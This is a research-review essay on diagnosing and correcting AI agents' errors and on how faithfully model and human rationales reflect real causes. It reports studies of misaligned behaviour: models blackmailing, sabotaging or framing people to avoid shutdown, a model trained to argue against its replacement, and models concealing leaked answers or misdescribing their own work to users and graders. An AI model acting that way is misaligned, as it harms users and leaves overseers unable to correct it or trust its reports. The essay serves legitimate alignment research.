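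Other studies found the gap in the opposite error, where a model should ask but doesn't. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, most of them now old. When told to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognized 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When told to answer the same questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. A newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, behaved similarly in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026). It asked about no more than 2% of vague requests, while two human annotators wanted to ask about at least 96%. Not all language models, then, tend to ask needless questions, and a supervisor may see either error depending on the model.

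### What happened to the fixes

The obvious way to use a correction is to tell the model not to repeat the mistake. Zavattari and colleagues did this by adding an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions to Qwen's system prompt, which it receives before each task. They compared this with gated steering, which changes the model's activations only when the ambiguity probe classifies the request as clear and the decision probe predicts that the model will ask a question. Steering makes a single change along the decision direction, and the model writes the rest of its reply without intervention. If the workspace holds two drafts for Sam, steering should stay off so that the model can ask.

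Each of three runs used 200 new requests. An automated overseer watched some of the requests and intervened when it saw an error. The last two columns also count errors in the requests it did not watch.

| Run | Interventions, unchanged model | With the instruction | With gated steering | All errors, unchanged model | All errors, gated steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 80 | 9 | 91 | 24 |
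| 2 | 65 | 66 | 0 | 86 | 17 |
| 3 | 72 | 82 | 2 | 95 | 16 |

The instruction increased interventions in every run, but the rise from 65 to 66 is negligible, and the overseer magnifies differences because it watches more closely after it catches an error. The safest conclusion is that the instruction did not help. "Do not ask unnecessary questions" also leaves the model to decide what is unnecessary. A good rationale would contain a more specific norm, such as "ask only if several items fit", which gives the model a condition to check. That norm is worth trying before giving up on instructions.

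Gated steering removed 74 to 83% of all errors. In each run, it also stopped the agent from asking only two to four of its roughly 93 legitimate questions. The agent acted on those ambiguous requests instead, which raised the number of such actions from 8 to 11, 6 to 8 and 5 to 9 per hundred. The overseer counted acting on the wrong draft as no worse than asking a needless question, though most users would mind it more.

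The team also measured a "style" direction in gemma, the difference between its activations when it was told always to ask and when it was told never to ask. Moving gemma a moderate distance along this direction flipped all 76 held-out errors, compared with 9 for the decision direction, and the style direction also worked better in gated steering. The two directions overlapped substantially on gemma but hardly at all on Qwen. So the direction that best changes an action need not represent the reason for it. The team credits the gate for the method's precision.

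Steering does not always work. In *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models had to flag patients' messages that described a hazard. One model missed 79 of 144 hazards, even though a probe of that model could separate hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly. The best steering method corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught. Steering was more successful in *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that failed to call tools they needed. Its gate could also suppress unneeded calls, and on one small model it cut the rate of false calls from 15% to 5% while improving the overall balance of missed and false calls.

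Steering needs special software every time the model runs, so Zavattari and colleagues also tried to build the correction into the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. For each model, they trained one version only in the layers around the point where the decision could be changed, and another in all layers. Both learned from the same corrected actions, without written reasons. To pass, a version had to halve the interventions, cut the overseer's total workload by at least half, keep nearly all legitimate questions and retain its general abilities.

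| Model | Training a few layers: runs passed | Training all layers: runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Training only the layers where the decision could be changed helped on Qwen, but training all layers was usually better on the other models. On gemma, the narrower training made the model stop asking questions, even when two items fitted. The team had written down a rule for predicting which method would work better, based on the overlap between the style and decision directions, but it failed on the first new model. A revised rule based on layer depth failed later, and the team did not propose a third. A successful activation intervention is therefore a poor guide to how to retrain a model.

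### The order of tests

Before the needless question, the team studied another error, in which models repeated a question the user had already answered. Before looking inside any model, the team tested a change to the scaffold on two of the three models that made this error. The models stopped repeating the question once the scaffold showed them that they had already asked it. An engineer who had started by changing the weights might have trained the model never to ask twice, even when the user's answer was unclear.

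The team suggests starting with the scaffold, then trying an instruction, gated steering and finally a change to the weights, since each takes less work and is easier to undo than the next. The scaffold should also come first because a test inside the model doesn't check whether the input is correct. If the scaffold has dropped a message or added an old file, the model may be reasoning correctly from a bad input, and its activations will show only that reasoning. The table applies this order to a supervisor's claim that the agent "thought there were two drafts".

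| What to change | Test on Sam's draft | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Look at what the model actually received. If it includes an archived copy, remove it and rerun. | If the question disappears, the model may well have registered two drafts, but the scaffold supplied the second one. |
| Prompt | Add the supervisor's norm to the instructions and run both a clear and an ambiguous twin. | If only the needless question disappears, the team has a repair. The cause is still open. |
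| Activations | Read the ambiguity probe, then change the representation of ambiguity and see whether the model still asks. | If the probe reads "clear", the stated cause is doubtful. If making the request "clearer" stops the question, the cause gains support. |
| Weights | Train on corrected actions and test on new twins. | Success shows that training can remove the error, but says little about what produced it. |

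A team that only wants to fix an error can stop once a fix works without suppressing questions the agent should ask. Finding out whether the stated reason was true requires examining the model's activations, because a better instruction can remove an error whatever its cause. Many teams cannot do this because companies that sell access to closed models generally do not expose the activations. Their customers can test context and prompts but must leave most stated causes unconfirmed.

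The tests also need repeating after each change. When the team trained all of Qwen's layers to stop needless questions, the model began asking again after getting an answer, in 9% to 15% of cases. This time the scaffold was showing it the earlier question, so the same visible error now came from the weights.

### Applying this to human rationales

Nobody in the study wrote a rationale. The labels came from a fixed rule that had access to the correct item. Two annotators, one of them the lead author, checked samples of the labels and mostly agreed with them. The independent annotator's agreement with the rule (Cohen's kappa) was 0.90 on one sample and 0.92 on a second, up from 0.79 before three typing errors were corrected. This supports the rule's labels for when to intervene, but it does not show what people would have said about why the model asked. The explanation that failed in four families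 was the researchers' own statement of the natural suspicion.

Applying the result to human rationales is therefore an inference, which assumes that supervisors would offer the same explanation and that the errors they correct resemble these. The first assumption is plausible because people readily explain behavior by beliefs. The task was tiny, with one-line requests and three items. Only five of the thirteen model families qualified, because the method needs a model that sometimes asks and sometimes acts on clear requests. Of the other eight, three always asked, two almost never did and three could not keep to the reply format. The experiments show that a natural diagnosis can fit the visible behavior and still fail when tested, but they don't estimate how often human diagnoses are wrong.

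Agents that reason in writing before they act may behave differently. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), one version of a large Qwen model often judged correctly that it needed a tool and then failed to call it. Such cases were more common than the reverse by 42.6 percentage points. In a version that reasoned first, the difference was only 2.0 points.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a reasoning model that moved through a small grid to find a key and a door. They interrupted its reasoning and added a sentence stating that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time when it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and 62.5% of the time when it had been at least 95% sure. Changing its activations to steer it toward a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random change. They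 tested only certain layers and types of change, so the relevant activations may lie elsewhere. Even so, for an agent like this, a test of a stated cause has to include the reasoning text as well as the activations.

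## What the agent's own explanation adds

Teams that cannot examine a model's activations can still read what it writes. The agent that asked about Sam's draft may have written "I see two drafts that could match" before its question. If it wrote nothing beforehand, the supervisor can ask why it raised the question, and it might reply that it was unsure whether an archived copy counted. The supervisor can copy either explanation into the stated-cause field of a correction form, where it looks like the supervisor's own diagnosis.

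### Reasoning before an action and explanations after it

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. A model produces text piece by piece, and the input for each piece includes everything it has written so far. Reasoning that comes before an action can therefore be one of its causes, and researchers can test whether it was. An explanation that the supervisor requests afterwards cannot have influenced the action and can at best describe its cause correctly.

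It is unclear what such a description could draw on. If the supervisor asks within the same conversation, the model can still use its internal representations of the earlier text, so some trace of the decision process may be available. But nothing makes the model use that trace, and a guess based on the transcript would read the same. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely because a model generates explanations the same way it generates other answers, without information about how it reached those answers. If the supervisor pastes the log into a new conversation, the model has only the information available to any reader of the log.

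Asking an agent in advance to give reasons can change its behavior. The same paper cites studies in which models performed worse when the prompt asked them to explain themselves. A team that turns on explanations to learn why an agent asks needless questions should first check that the agent still asks them when explanations are on.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer, researchers need to know at least one influence, so they add one. They ask the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer B. If the model switches to B when the hint appears, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

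disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning admits using the hint ÷ all switched answers

In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, the best known of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now long out of date. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted disclosure better than its size did. The rates also depend on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 switched answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

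Young used a keyword count and found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that the models suppress the admission, though a final answer may also omit it because it is short. Either way, a supervisor who reads only the agent's final answer learns much less than one who reads its reasoning.

An agent gets much of its information from tools, and its reasoning is less open about how that information affects its answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models questions with two sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained signs of which side the user preferred, with the same text placed either in the user's message or in a tool result. The team counted reasoning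 as open only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer, since a model can mention a preference and then follow it without saying so.

All 15 models disclosed this decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a user message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points. The models also disclosed the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it.

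These rates are less certain than those from switched answers. The team kept only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but with two sides to choose from, some answers would have matched the user's preference anyway. In those cases, the cue had no influence for the model to disclose. Still, the result is a reason for caution in cases like Sam's draft, where an archived copy would turn up in a search result and the agent's reasoning might never mention it.

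Newer commercial models also leave out where their answers come from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test using coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, for example in a change that someone had reversed. In 70.1% of cases, the model used the leaked answer without telling the user. The sample was small, and the test covered the model's final message rather than its reasoning. In a separate test, the model followed instructions about what to leave out of its reasoning more reliably than all but one earlier Claude model. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

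A hint test checks only whether a model's explanation leaves out the hint. An explanation that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else that led to the answer, so a disclosure rate of 90% does not mean that 90% of the stated causes are true.

### Removing or replacing the reasoning

Another test is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes too. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, trained Qwen3-8B to choose between an expert's action and an alternative that the untrained model had proposed. They rewarded the model for picking the expert's action, regardless of the content of its reasoning. They tested it before and after this training on 400 new pairs of actions from a text game about household tasks.

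In the first condition, the model reasoned freely. In the second, the software closed the reasoning block before the model could write in it. In the third, the team filled the block with a plausible but wrong rationale for the alternative, as though the model had written it, and asked the model only for its final choice.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
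| Correct without reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct after the planted wrong rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Chose the action that the planted rationale favored | 81.75% | 28.25% |

Removing the trained model's reasoning lowered its accuracy by 5.75 points, a net loss of 23 correct choices in 400. So the reasoning did affect some choices, but the model still made most choices correctly without it. The untrained model lost no accuracy when its reasoning was removed, yet a planted rationale could almost always steer it away from the right action. Both results are possible if the model's own reasoning usually supported the choice it would have made anyway, or if removing the reasoning changed many choices for the better and about as many for the worse. Changes that cancel out don't show up in accuracy, so a test of influence should also count how many individual actions changed.

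The fall from 81.75% to 28.25% needs a similar adjustment, because both figures include cases where the model would have picked the alternative without the planted rationale. When reasoning freely, the untrained model could have picked it in up to 55% of cases and the trained model in up to 13.5%. The rationale therefore raised that choice by at least about 27 points before training and about 15 after. Training made the model harder to mislead, but by how much is uncertain.

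### Why influence is not a full account

Suppose the scaffold's instructions tell the agent to confirm anything it can't undo. The agent writes "I should check which draft the user means" and then asks. If the team deletes the agent's sentence, the agent ships the draft without asking. The sentence passes the removal test because it did help lead to the question. But a supervisor who copies it into a rationale will describe an agent that was unsure which draft the user meant, when the instruction prompted the check.

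An agent's account can also leave out influences on its choices. The trained model in the household game chose correctly in about half of the cases even when given a wrong rationale, so something other than that text must have determined those choices. This robustness is desirable, but the stronger these other influences are, the less the agent's reasoning explains. Planting a rationale also shows only how the model responds to that text. The model's own reasoning might work differently, and might help for reasons that have little to do with its meaning, such as giving the model more steps in which to compute.

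Even useful reasoning may contain steps that don't affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) scores separately whether a step is necessary for the answer and whether it is sufficient. It also describes a study in which corrupting a step no longer affected the answer once the model was 70 to 85% of the way through its reasoning. A supervisor who quotes the last sentence an agent wrote before acting may therefore be quoting one that had no effect on the action.

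Models may also construct their reasons as they write. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes on models that decide whether to act or hold back. Before the reasoning began, the probes predicted the decision little better than the prompt's text did. After it ended, they predicted the decision well, which suggests that the decision formed during the reasoning. The reason the model eventually gave mostly did not match what the probes found at the start. Training made the stated reasons agree more often with the correct label, but *Why2Speak* warns that this is not evidence of faithfulness, because a model can learn which reason to write.

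In some transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, Anthropic found that an early version of Mythos 5.1 reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action when it seemed to have already decided. The evidence came from a tool that translates the model's activations into text, and these translations are uncertain. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a tool helped an AI agent predict how two other models would respond to edited prompts. The agent did no better with the tool than with the transcript alone.

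### How a model explained its addition

The clearest example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Researchers there traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers such as 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. They found two paths that run in parallel:

- One path estimates the rough size of the sum and places it somewhere near 92.
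- The other works on the last digits. It has in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The model combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked how it got that answer, the model described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

That explanation is correct arithmetic, and nothing in the conversation contradicts it. It probably doesn't match the model's computation because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, which produced the parallel paths. It learned to explain addition from text by people, who carry the 1. Nisbett and Wilson similarly proposed that the shoppers gave reasons their culture considers plausible.

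The case covers only one old model and one simple task. The researchers traced the paths through an approximate copy of the model, which can miss parts of the computation. The model also gave its explanation after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying first, the written digits could have helped produce the sum, and the researchers could have tested this by removing them.

### Can models report their internal states?

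The addition case leaves open whether models can ever report what goes on inside them. Researchers say a model has *privileged access* when it can use information about itself that an outside observer of its behavior does not have. Some apparently successful self-reports turned out not to need it. For example, one model could identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its text is. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), another model that read the same text could identify the setting just as well, so the first may have relied on the text's style.

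*Concept injection* is a stricter test. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted those on ordinary text. They added the difference to the model's activations in another conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported the injection and identified the concept. It had not yet written anything that could have revealed the concept, so the report must have depended on its internal state.

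*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detect injections about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. Results on open models depend heavily on the prompt. In one study it describes, accurate information about how introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, but in *Latent Introspection* (2026), a similar document lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but asks whether they represent their own state or merely react to something irregular and then report it.

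A more basic objection, for someone who collects rationales, is that concept injection tests only whether a model can report what is in it now. Nisbett and Wilson tested whether people's accounts of *why* they had acted were more accurate than an observer's. A model could pass every concept injection test and still be unable to explain why it asked about Sam's draft.

The objection holds for concept injection, but other researchers have made the comparison with outsiders, with mixed results:

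- Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behavior. Another model trained on the same data did equally well, so they found no sign of privileged access.
- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained their own computations better than other models could, even more capable ones. They needed special training to do so.
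- In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behavior more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. Part of this advantage may come from the model's access to its written reasoning, but models without such reasoning also showed it.

The studies may disagree because their tasks differ. Together they suggest that a model's account of itself can contain information an outsider lacks, but they don't show that any particular account is true.

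### When a corrector may rely on the agent's words

A corrector can safely use the agent's explanation as a source of hypotheses, because the team can then test them. Karvonen and colleagues show how to do this without access to activations. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. One possible cause was the parameter names, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. A complete investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost about one to two dollars. Similarly, if an agent blames an archived copy of Sam's draft, the team can test that explanation by removing the copy and rerunning the request.

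Asking the agent for a testable explanation also helps. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to propose an edit to the input that would change their own decision. Larger models proposed edits that changed the decision more often. Guiding the models with a rationale made their edits look more like human explanations but less faithful, so a convincing style is not a reason to trust an explanation.

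The team can check what the agent says it did against the trajectory, as it can with a corrector's claims. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 wrote that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no tool for running code. A reader who knew which tools it had could have caught this. An agent's admission that it used something is also stronger evidence than its failure to mention it. If the reasoning mentions an archived copy, it is worth checking whether the agent used it. If the reasoning doesn't mention one, the hint experiments suggest that the agent may still have used it.

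An agent's explanations call for more caution in complicated situations. *TriEx* (2026) compared the reasons poker-playing models gave with the odds and the models' moves. Most explanations were consistent in the first betting round, but far more contained contradictions or left out relevant beliefs once there were cards on the table. An explanation that passes this check could still misdescribe what happened inside the model.

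Reviewers can easily adopt an agent's account without noticing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a blogger skimming runs that automated graders had marked as cheating. The graders seemed to be wrong, given what Claude Fable 5.2 had written about its solutions. The blogger then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the code differed from those in the model's description, and that the graders had been right. The blogger calls the work very tentative, but a hurried supervisor could make the same mistake.

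A rationale copied from the agent therefore adds no evidence about the cause. Call the cause C, and suppose the agent has already written it down. How much the corrector's agreement adds depends on this ratio:

P(corrector writes C, if C is true) ÷ P(corrector writes C, if C is false)

A corrector who always copies the agent writes C whether or not it is true, so the ratio is 1 and the odds that C is true don't change, even if ten supervisors copy the same line. If a corrector instead examines the search results first, and writes C in 80% of the cases where it is true and 20% of those where it is false, the ratio is 4 and the odds quadruple.

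A person's explanation may not be independent of the agent's even if the person never reads the agent's text. A person asked how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 would probably also have described carrying the 1. The two explanations would have matched because the person and the model had both learned the schoolbook method, but neither would have described how the model actually did the sum.

Having a second model check the rationale does not solve the problem, because the rationale may influence the model's judgment. Some judges similarly depend on an agent's written reasoning to find a faulty step. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) had a model judge whether evidence supported an answer. They kept the evidence and answer the same but planted errors in the accompanying rationale. Even when the prompt did not ask the model to check the rationale, the errors changed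 its judgment in 10 to 22% of cases, while harmless rewording did so in at most 2.5%. When the prompt did ask, the model often rejected the flawed rationales but accepted some. People reviewed ten of those it had accepted, and either rejected or marked as unclear nine of them.

The rule that supervisors write their own account before they see the agent's question should therefore also cover the agent's reasoning. The team should record the source of each later change to the account, and the labels "own inference", "read in the agent's reasoning" and "agent's answer when asked" are enough. When the team counts support for a cause, everything from the agent's words in one run should count as one piece of evidence.

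## What training on reasons changes

A developer can use a rationale as training text even if it misdiagnoses the agent's error. Suppose a supervisor overrides the question about Sam's draft and writes, "It thought there were two drafts. It should ask only if several items fit." Even if the first sentence is wrong, training on the second may teach the agent to count the drafts before it asks. Experiments from 2026 suggest that reasons can improve a model in this way even when they don't describe what caused its old errors. The content of the reasons also affects what the model learns, so training on a bad norm can do harm.

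### How critique training works

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on critiques, written accounts of what was wrong with an action. In their method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), a student model learns from a critic model's comments. They tested four students on two kinds of task. In the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, an agent uses tools to serve simulated customers under a written company policy. In WebShop, an agent searches a simulated online store and has to buy a product that meets every part of a request.

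The training has four steps:

1. The student attempts each training task 16 times.
2. The critic judges every action the student took. For each mistake, it writes a critique of about one sentence and the action the student should have taken.
3. Software turns these judgments into training examples. If an action was right, the student learns to repeat it. If it was wrong, the example keeps the mistake and adds a fixed notice that a coach has flagged it. The student then learns to write the critique, followed by the corrected action.
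4. After training, the student works alone. It receives no notices, and nobody asks it to criticize itself.

Let *h* be the record up to a given step, *a* the student's action, *n* the notice, *c* the critique and *a*′ the corrected action. The training examples are then:

right action: *h* → *a*

mistake: *h* + *a* + *n* → *c* + *a*′

Training raises the probability of the text after the arrow, given the text before it. Mistakes count ten times as much as right actions, but leaving out the right actions lowered one student's success rate on τ²-Bench from 60.3% to 53.2%. A log of human corrections contains only the mistakes, so a team that wants to train this way should also keep the steps nobody objected to.

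The table shows how Sam's draft would look as training data under CAFT and three simpler methods. The last column gives the average success rate in the actual tests, which did not include Sam's draft.

| Method | What the student sees | What it learns to write | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 42.8% |
| Corrected action alone | The request and the workspace | The command to ship the draft | 51.2% |
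| Correction after the mistake | The request, the workspace, its needless question and the notice | The command to ship the draft | 52.5% |
| Critique after the mistake | The request, the workspace, its needless question and the notice | "I asked which draft to ship, but only one was addressed to Sam." | 57.4% |
| CAFT | The request, the workspace, its needless question and the notice | The critique, then the command | 59.5% |

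Training with CAFT did better than training on corrected actions alone in all eight combinations of student model and task, by 8.4 percentage points on average. Much of that average came from Nemotron 3 Nano 4B on WebShop, which reached 31.6% with corrected actions alone and 58.9% with CAFT. The average gain in the other seven combinations was 5.6 points. Training on critiques alone also did better than training on corrected actions alone in every combination, by 5.0 points on average, or 3.1 without Nemotron on WebShop.

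A critique often implies the right action, which may explain why a student learns more without ever practicing that action. One example in the critic's instructions for WebShop, "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", makes it clear that the student should select the color first. It also names the condition that made the click wrong, which may help the student with other products. Zeng and colleagues leave open why critiques help.

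### What the critic knew and what it wrote

A language model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote all of these critiques rather than a person, and it had information that the student lacked. On τ²-Bench, this was the reference solution, the criteria for success and the simulated customer's hidden instructions. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this information, the three smaller students' success rates fell by an average of 7.5 points. For two of them, CAFT then did worse than training on corrected actions from the informed critic. Replacing the critic's detailed instructions with minimal ones lowered success rates by only 2.7 points on average when the critic still had the privileged information.

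A less informed critic also flags different steps and proposes different corrections, so the loss of 7.5 points can't be attributed to less accurate reasons alone. If the result carries over to people, though, a team should put more effort into telling correctors what the task requires than into long guidelines for writing comments.

The critiques were also not honest reports of how anyone had decided. On WebShop, the critic could see which product the student was supposed to buy, but had instructions to justify its verdicts only by what the student could see. It could reject a product for being the wrong one, then write that it did not come in the requested size. The critic also wrote in the first person, as if it were the student. It did not examine the student's internals, and on τ²-Bench it had instructions to ignore the student's private reasoning.

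Such a critique may be wrong about how the student decided, and it may also differ from the critic's own reason. The method only requires the critique to correctly identify what was wrong with the action, and that was enough to improve the students. So a rationale can help an agent even if it doesn't accurately explain why the agent made the error. Nobody checked whether the critiques identified the true cause, so some may have.

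CAFT also helps when the critic is no stronger than the agent. When Gemma 4 31B criticized its own attempts using the privileged information, CAFT raised its success by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop. Corrected actions alone produced 1.6 points of the gain on τ²-Bench but 6.5 on WebShop. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) examines whether agents can improve by training only on their own reflections, and its title indicates that they can.

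Zeng and colleagues did not train a student on wrong or shuffled critiques, so the gain could come partly from having extra text between a mistake and its correction. *MetaShare* (2026), which tests records of past failures that a model reads in its prompt, uses a control that would suit critiques too. It shuffles the descriptions among the records but keeps their position, heading and number the same. A critique study could likewise pair each mistake with a critique of similar length written for a different mistake, and leave the corrected actions unchanged. If students trained this way did just as well, the gain would not come from the content of the critiques.

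### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic has used reasons to train Claude out of a more serious error. In fictional test scenarios, some earlier Claude models blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time across three kinds of scenario, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

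The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of good behavior. A model generated scenarios much like the tests, and a judge model kept only responses in which the assistant avoided the harmful option. This training lowered the rate to 15%. The team then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and working within established rules, and removed the instructions before training. In these responses, the assistant still avoided the harmful option but more often discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set of them lowered the rate to about 3%.

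The team uses "reasoning" to mean the explanation a user would read. Extended thinking, the private reasoning that Claude can write before it answers, was switched off in all this training data. The experiment therefore shows that training on displayed reasons can change what a model does, but not whether the model's private reasoning, or the computation behind its choice, came to match those reasons.

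The two sets of responses may have differed in more than their explanations. In a published example from the better set, the assistant plans to document the situation and raise the problem through proper channels, so the example also shows a constructive alternative. The amount of data does not explain why one set worked better, because the results were similar when the team cut every set to 8,000 examples.

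A second dataset makes it less likely that the model had only learned to recognize the test. In it, users faced the ethical dilemmas and asked the assistant for advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the rate was about 1%. Most of the benefit came from a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

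Kutasov and colleagues also offered a diagnosis of the original error. Earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so it had not prepared the model to act as an agent. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from its original training text, including science fiction. The new training data gave a norm and its justification by explaining why blackmail is wrong, but it did not include the suspected cause of the model's blackmail.

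### Testing the idea in small models

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried the same idea on simpler behaviors. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on math problems with boxed final answers, then checked whether it would also box its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. In one version of the training data, every response began with the statement that the model always puts its final answer in a box. In another, the opening sentence stated only that the question came from a larger set of problems.

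| Training data | Boxed answers outside math |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3% |
| Examples with a neutral sentence | 62.5% |
| Examples with the sentence about boxing | 94.5% |

The sentence about boxing states a norm without justifying it. It specifies how far the examples extend, and the model follows it well beyond math. The researchers say they have no explanation for the neutral sentence's effect. With other irrelevant sentences, the model produced boxes 21.5 to 44.5% of the time. Much of an apparent benefit from reasons can evidently come from text that gives no reason, so the missing control matters for CAFT.

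The researchers also trained a somewhat newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, to show concern for animals in its advice. Some training answers gave animal welfare as the reason for a recommendation, while others gave ordinary practical reasons for the same recommendation. On new questions, models trained on the welfare reasons expressed more concern for animals than those trained on the practical ones. This comparison is closer to an ideal test than the one with Claude, because the recommendation stayed the same while the reason changed. But a judge model scored how much concern the answers expressed, so a model that had only learned to talk about animal suffering would also score well.

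Reasons can also make an undesirable trait spread. A third experiment trained a model on answers that gave reasons to keep it running, such as the accumulated context that a shutdown would lose. The more explicit these reasons were, the more strongly the trained model argued against its own replacement in new scenarios. In one, it worked at a university help desk and kept recommending that it stay available during an account migration, though the user had asked only for a short note about an incident.

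### The same examples with different reasons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the content of a reason matters. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. The team first trained models on many artificial documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then trained them on examples of good behavior.

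In their simplest experiment, the examples expressed only preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they favor affordable things or because they favor American things. The team wrote one spec for each explanation and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec. Both copies then received the same cheese examples.

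The copy that had read about affordability generalized to preferring cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other generalized to more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Copies that had read the documents but had not been trained on the cheese examples showed these tendencies less strongly. The researchers had designed the examples to fit both explanations, so neither was the true origin of the preferences, but the explanation each copy read still determined what it learned from the examples.

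A correction leaves the same kind of gap. Replacing the question about Sam's draft with a command to ship it fits at least three norms:

- Ask only if several items fit.
- Never ask about drafts.
- Avoid interrupting the user.

All three support the same action for Sam's single draft. They differ when the workspace holds two drafts, and only under the first is it clear that the agent should ask. A thousand corrections of the same kind would not distinguish among the three if every workspace held a single draft. Stating the norm is powerful because one sentence, repeated across the training data, might distinguish them.

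This is also why a wrong norm is harmful. Suppose a tired supervisor writes "don't bother me with questions" next to a correct replacement action. Training on the action alone would teach the agent to handle clear requests sensibly, but adding the sentence could teach it to guess when it ought to ask. Checking the corrected actions would not reveal the problem. Li and colleagues did not study human corrections, so this is an inference from their result, but it suggests that a team should test a norm before training on it.

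Li and colleagues also tested a more realistic problem. Their models handled email for a company, discovered that they might be replaced and could do something harmful to prevent it. The spec explained, among other things, why fear of termination can undermine good judgment. Training on both the documents and the examples reduced harmful behavior from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. A rival method, which used examples with written reasoning but no documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. The advantage may disappear with enough data, since the rival method nearly matched it on Qwen3-32B with many more examples.

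In another test, all the specs contained the same five rules. One version also explained the values behind each rule, and another of the same length added more detailed rules instead. Both worked better than the rules alone, but the explanations did more to prevent models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify something harmful. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

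### Side effects of another model's words

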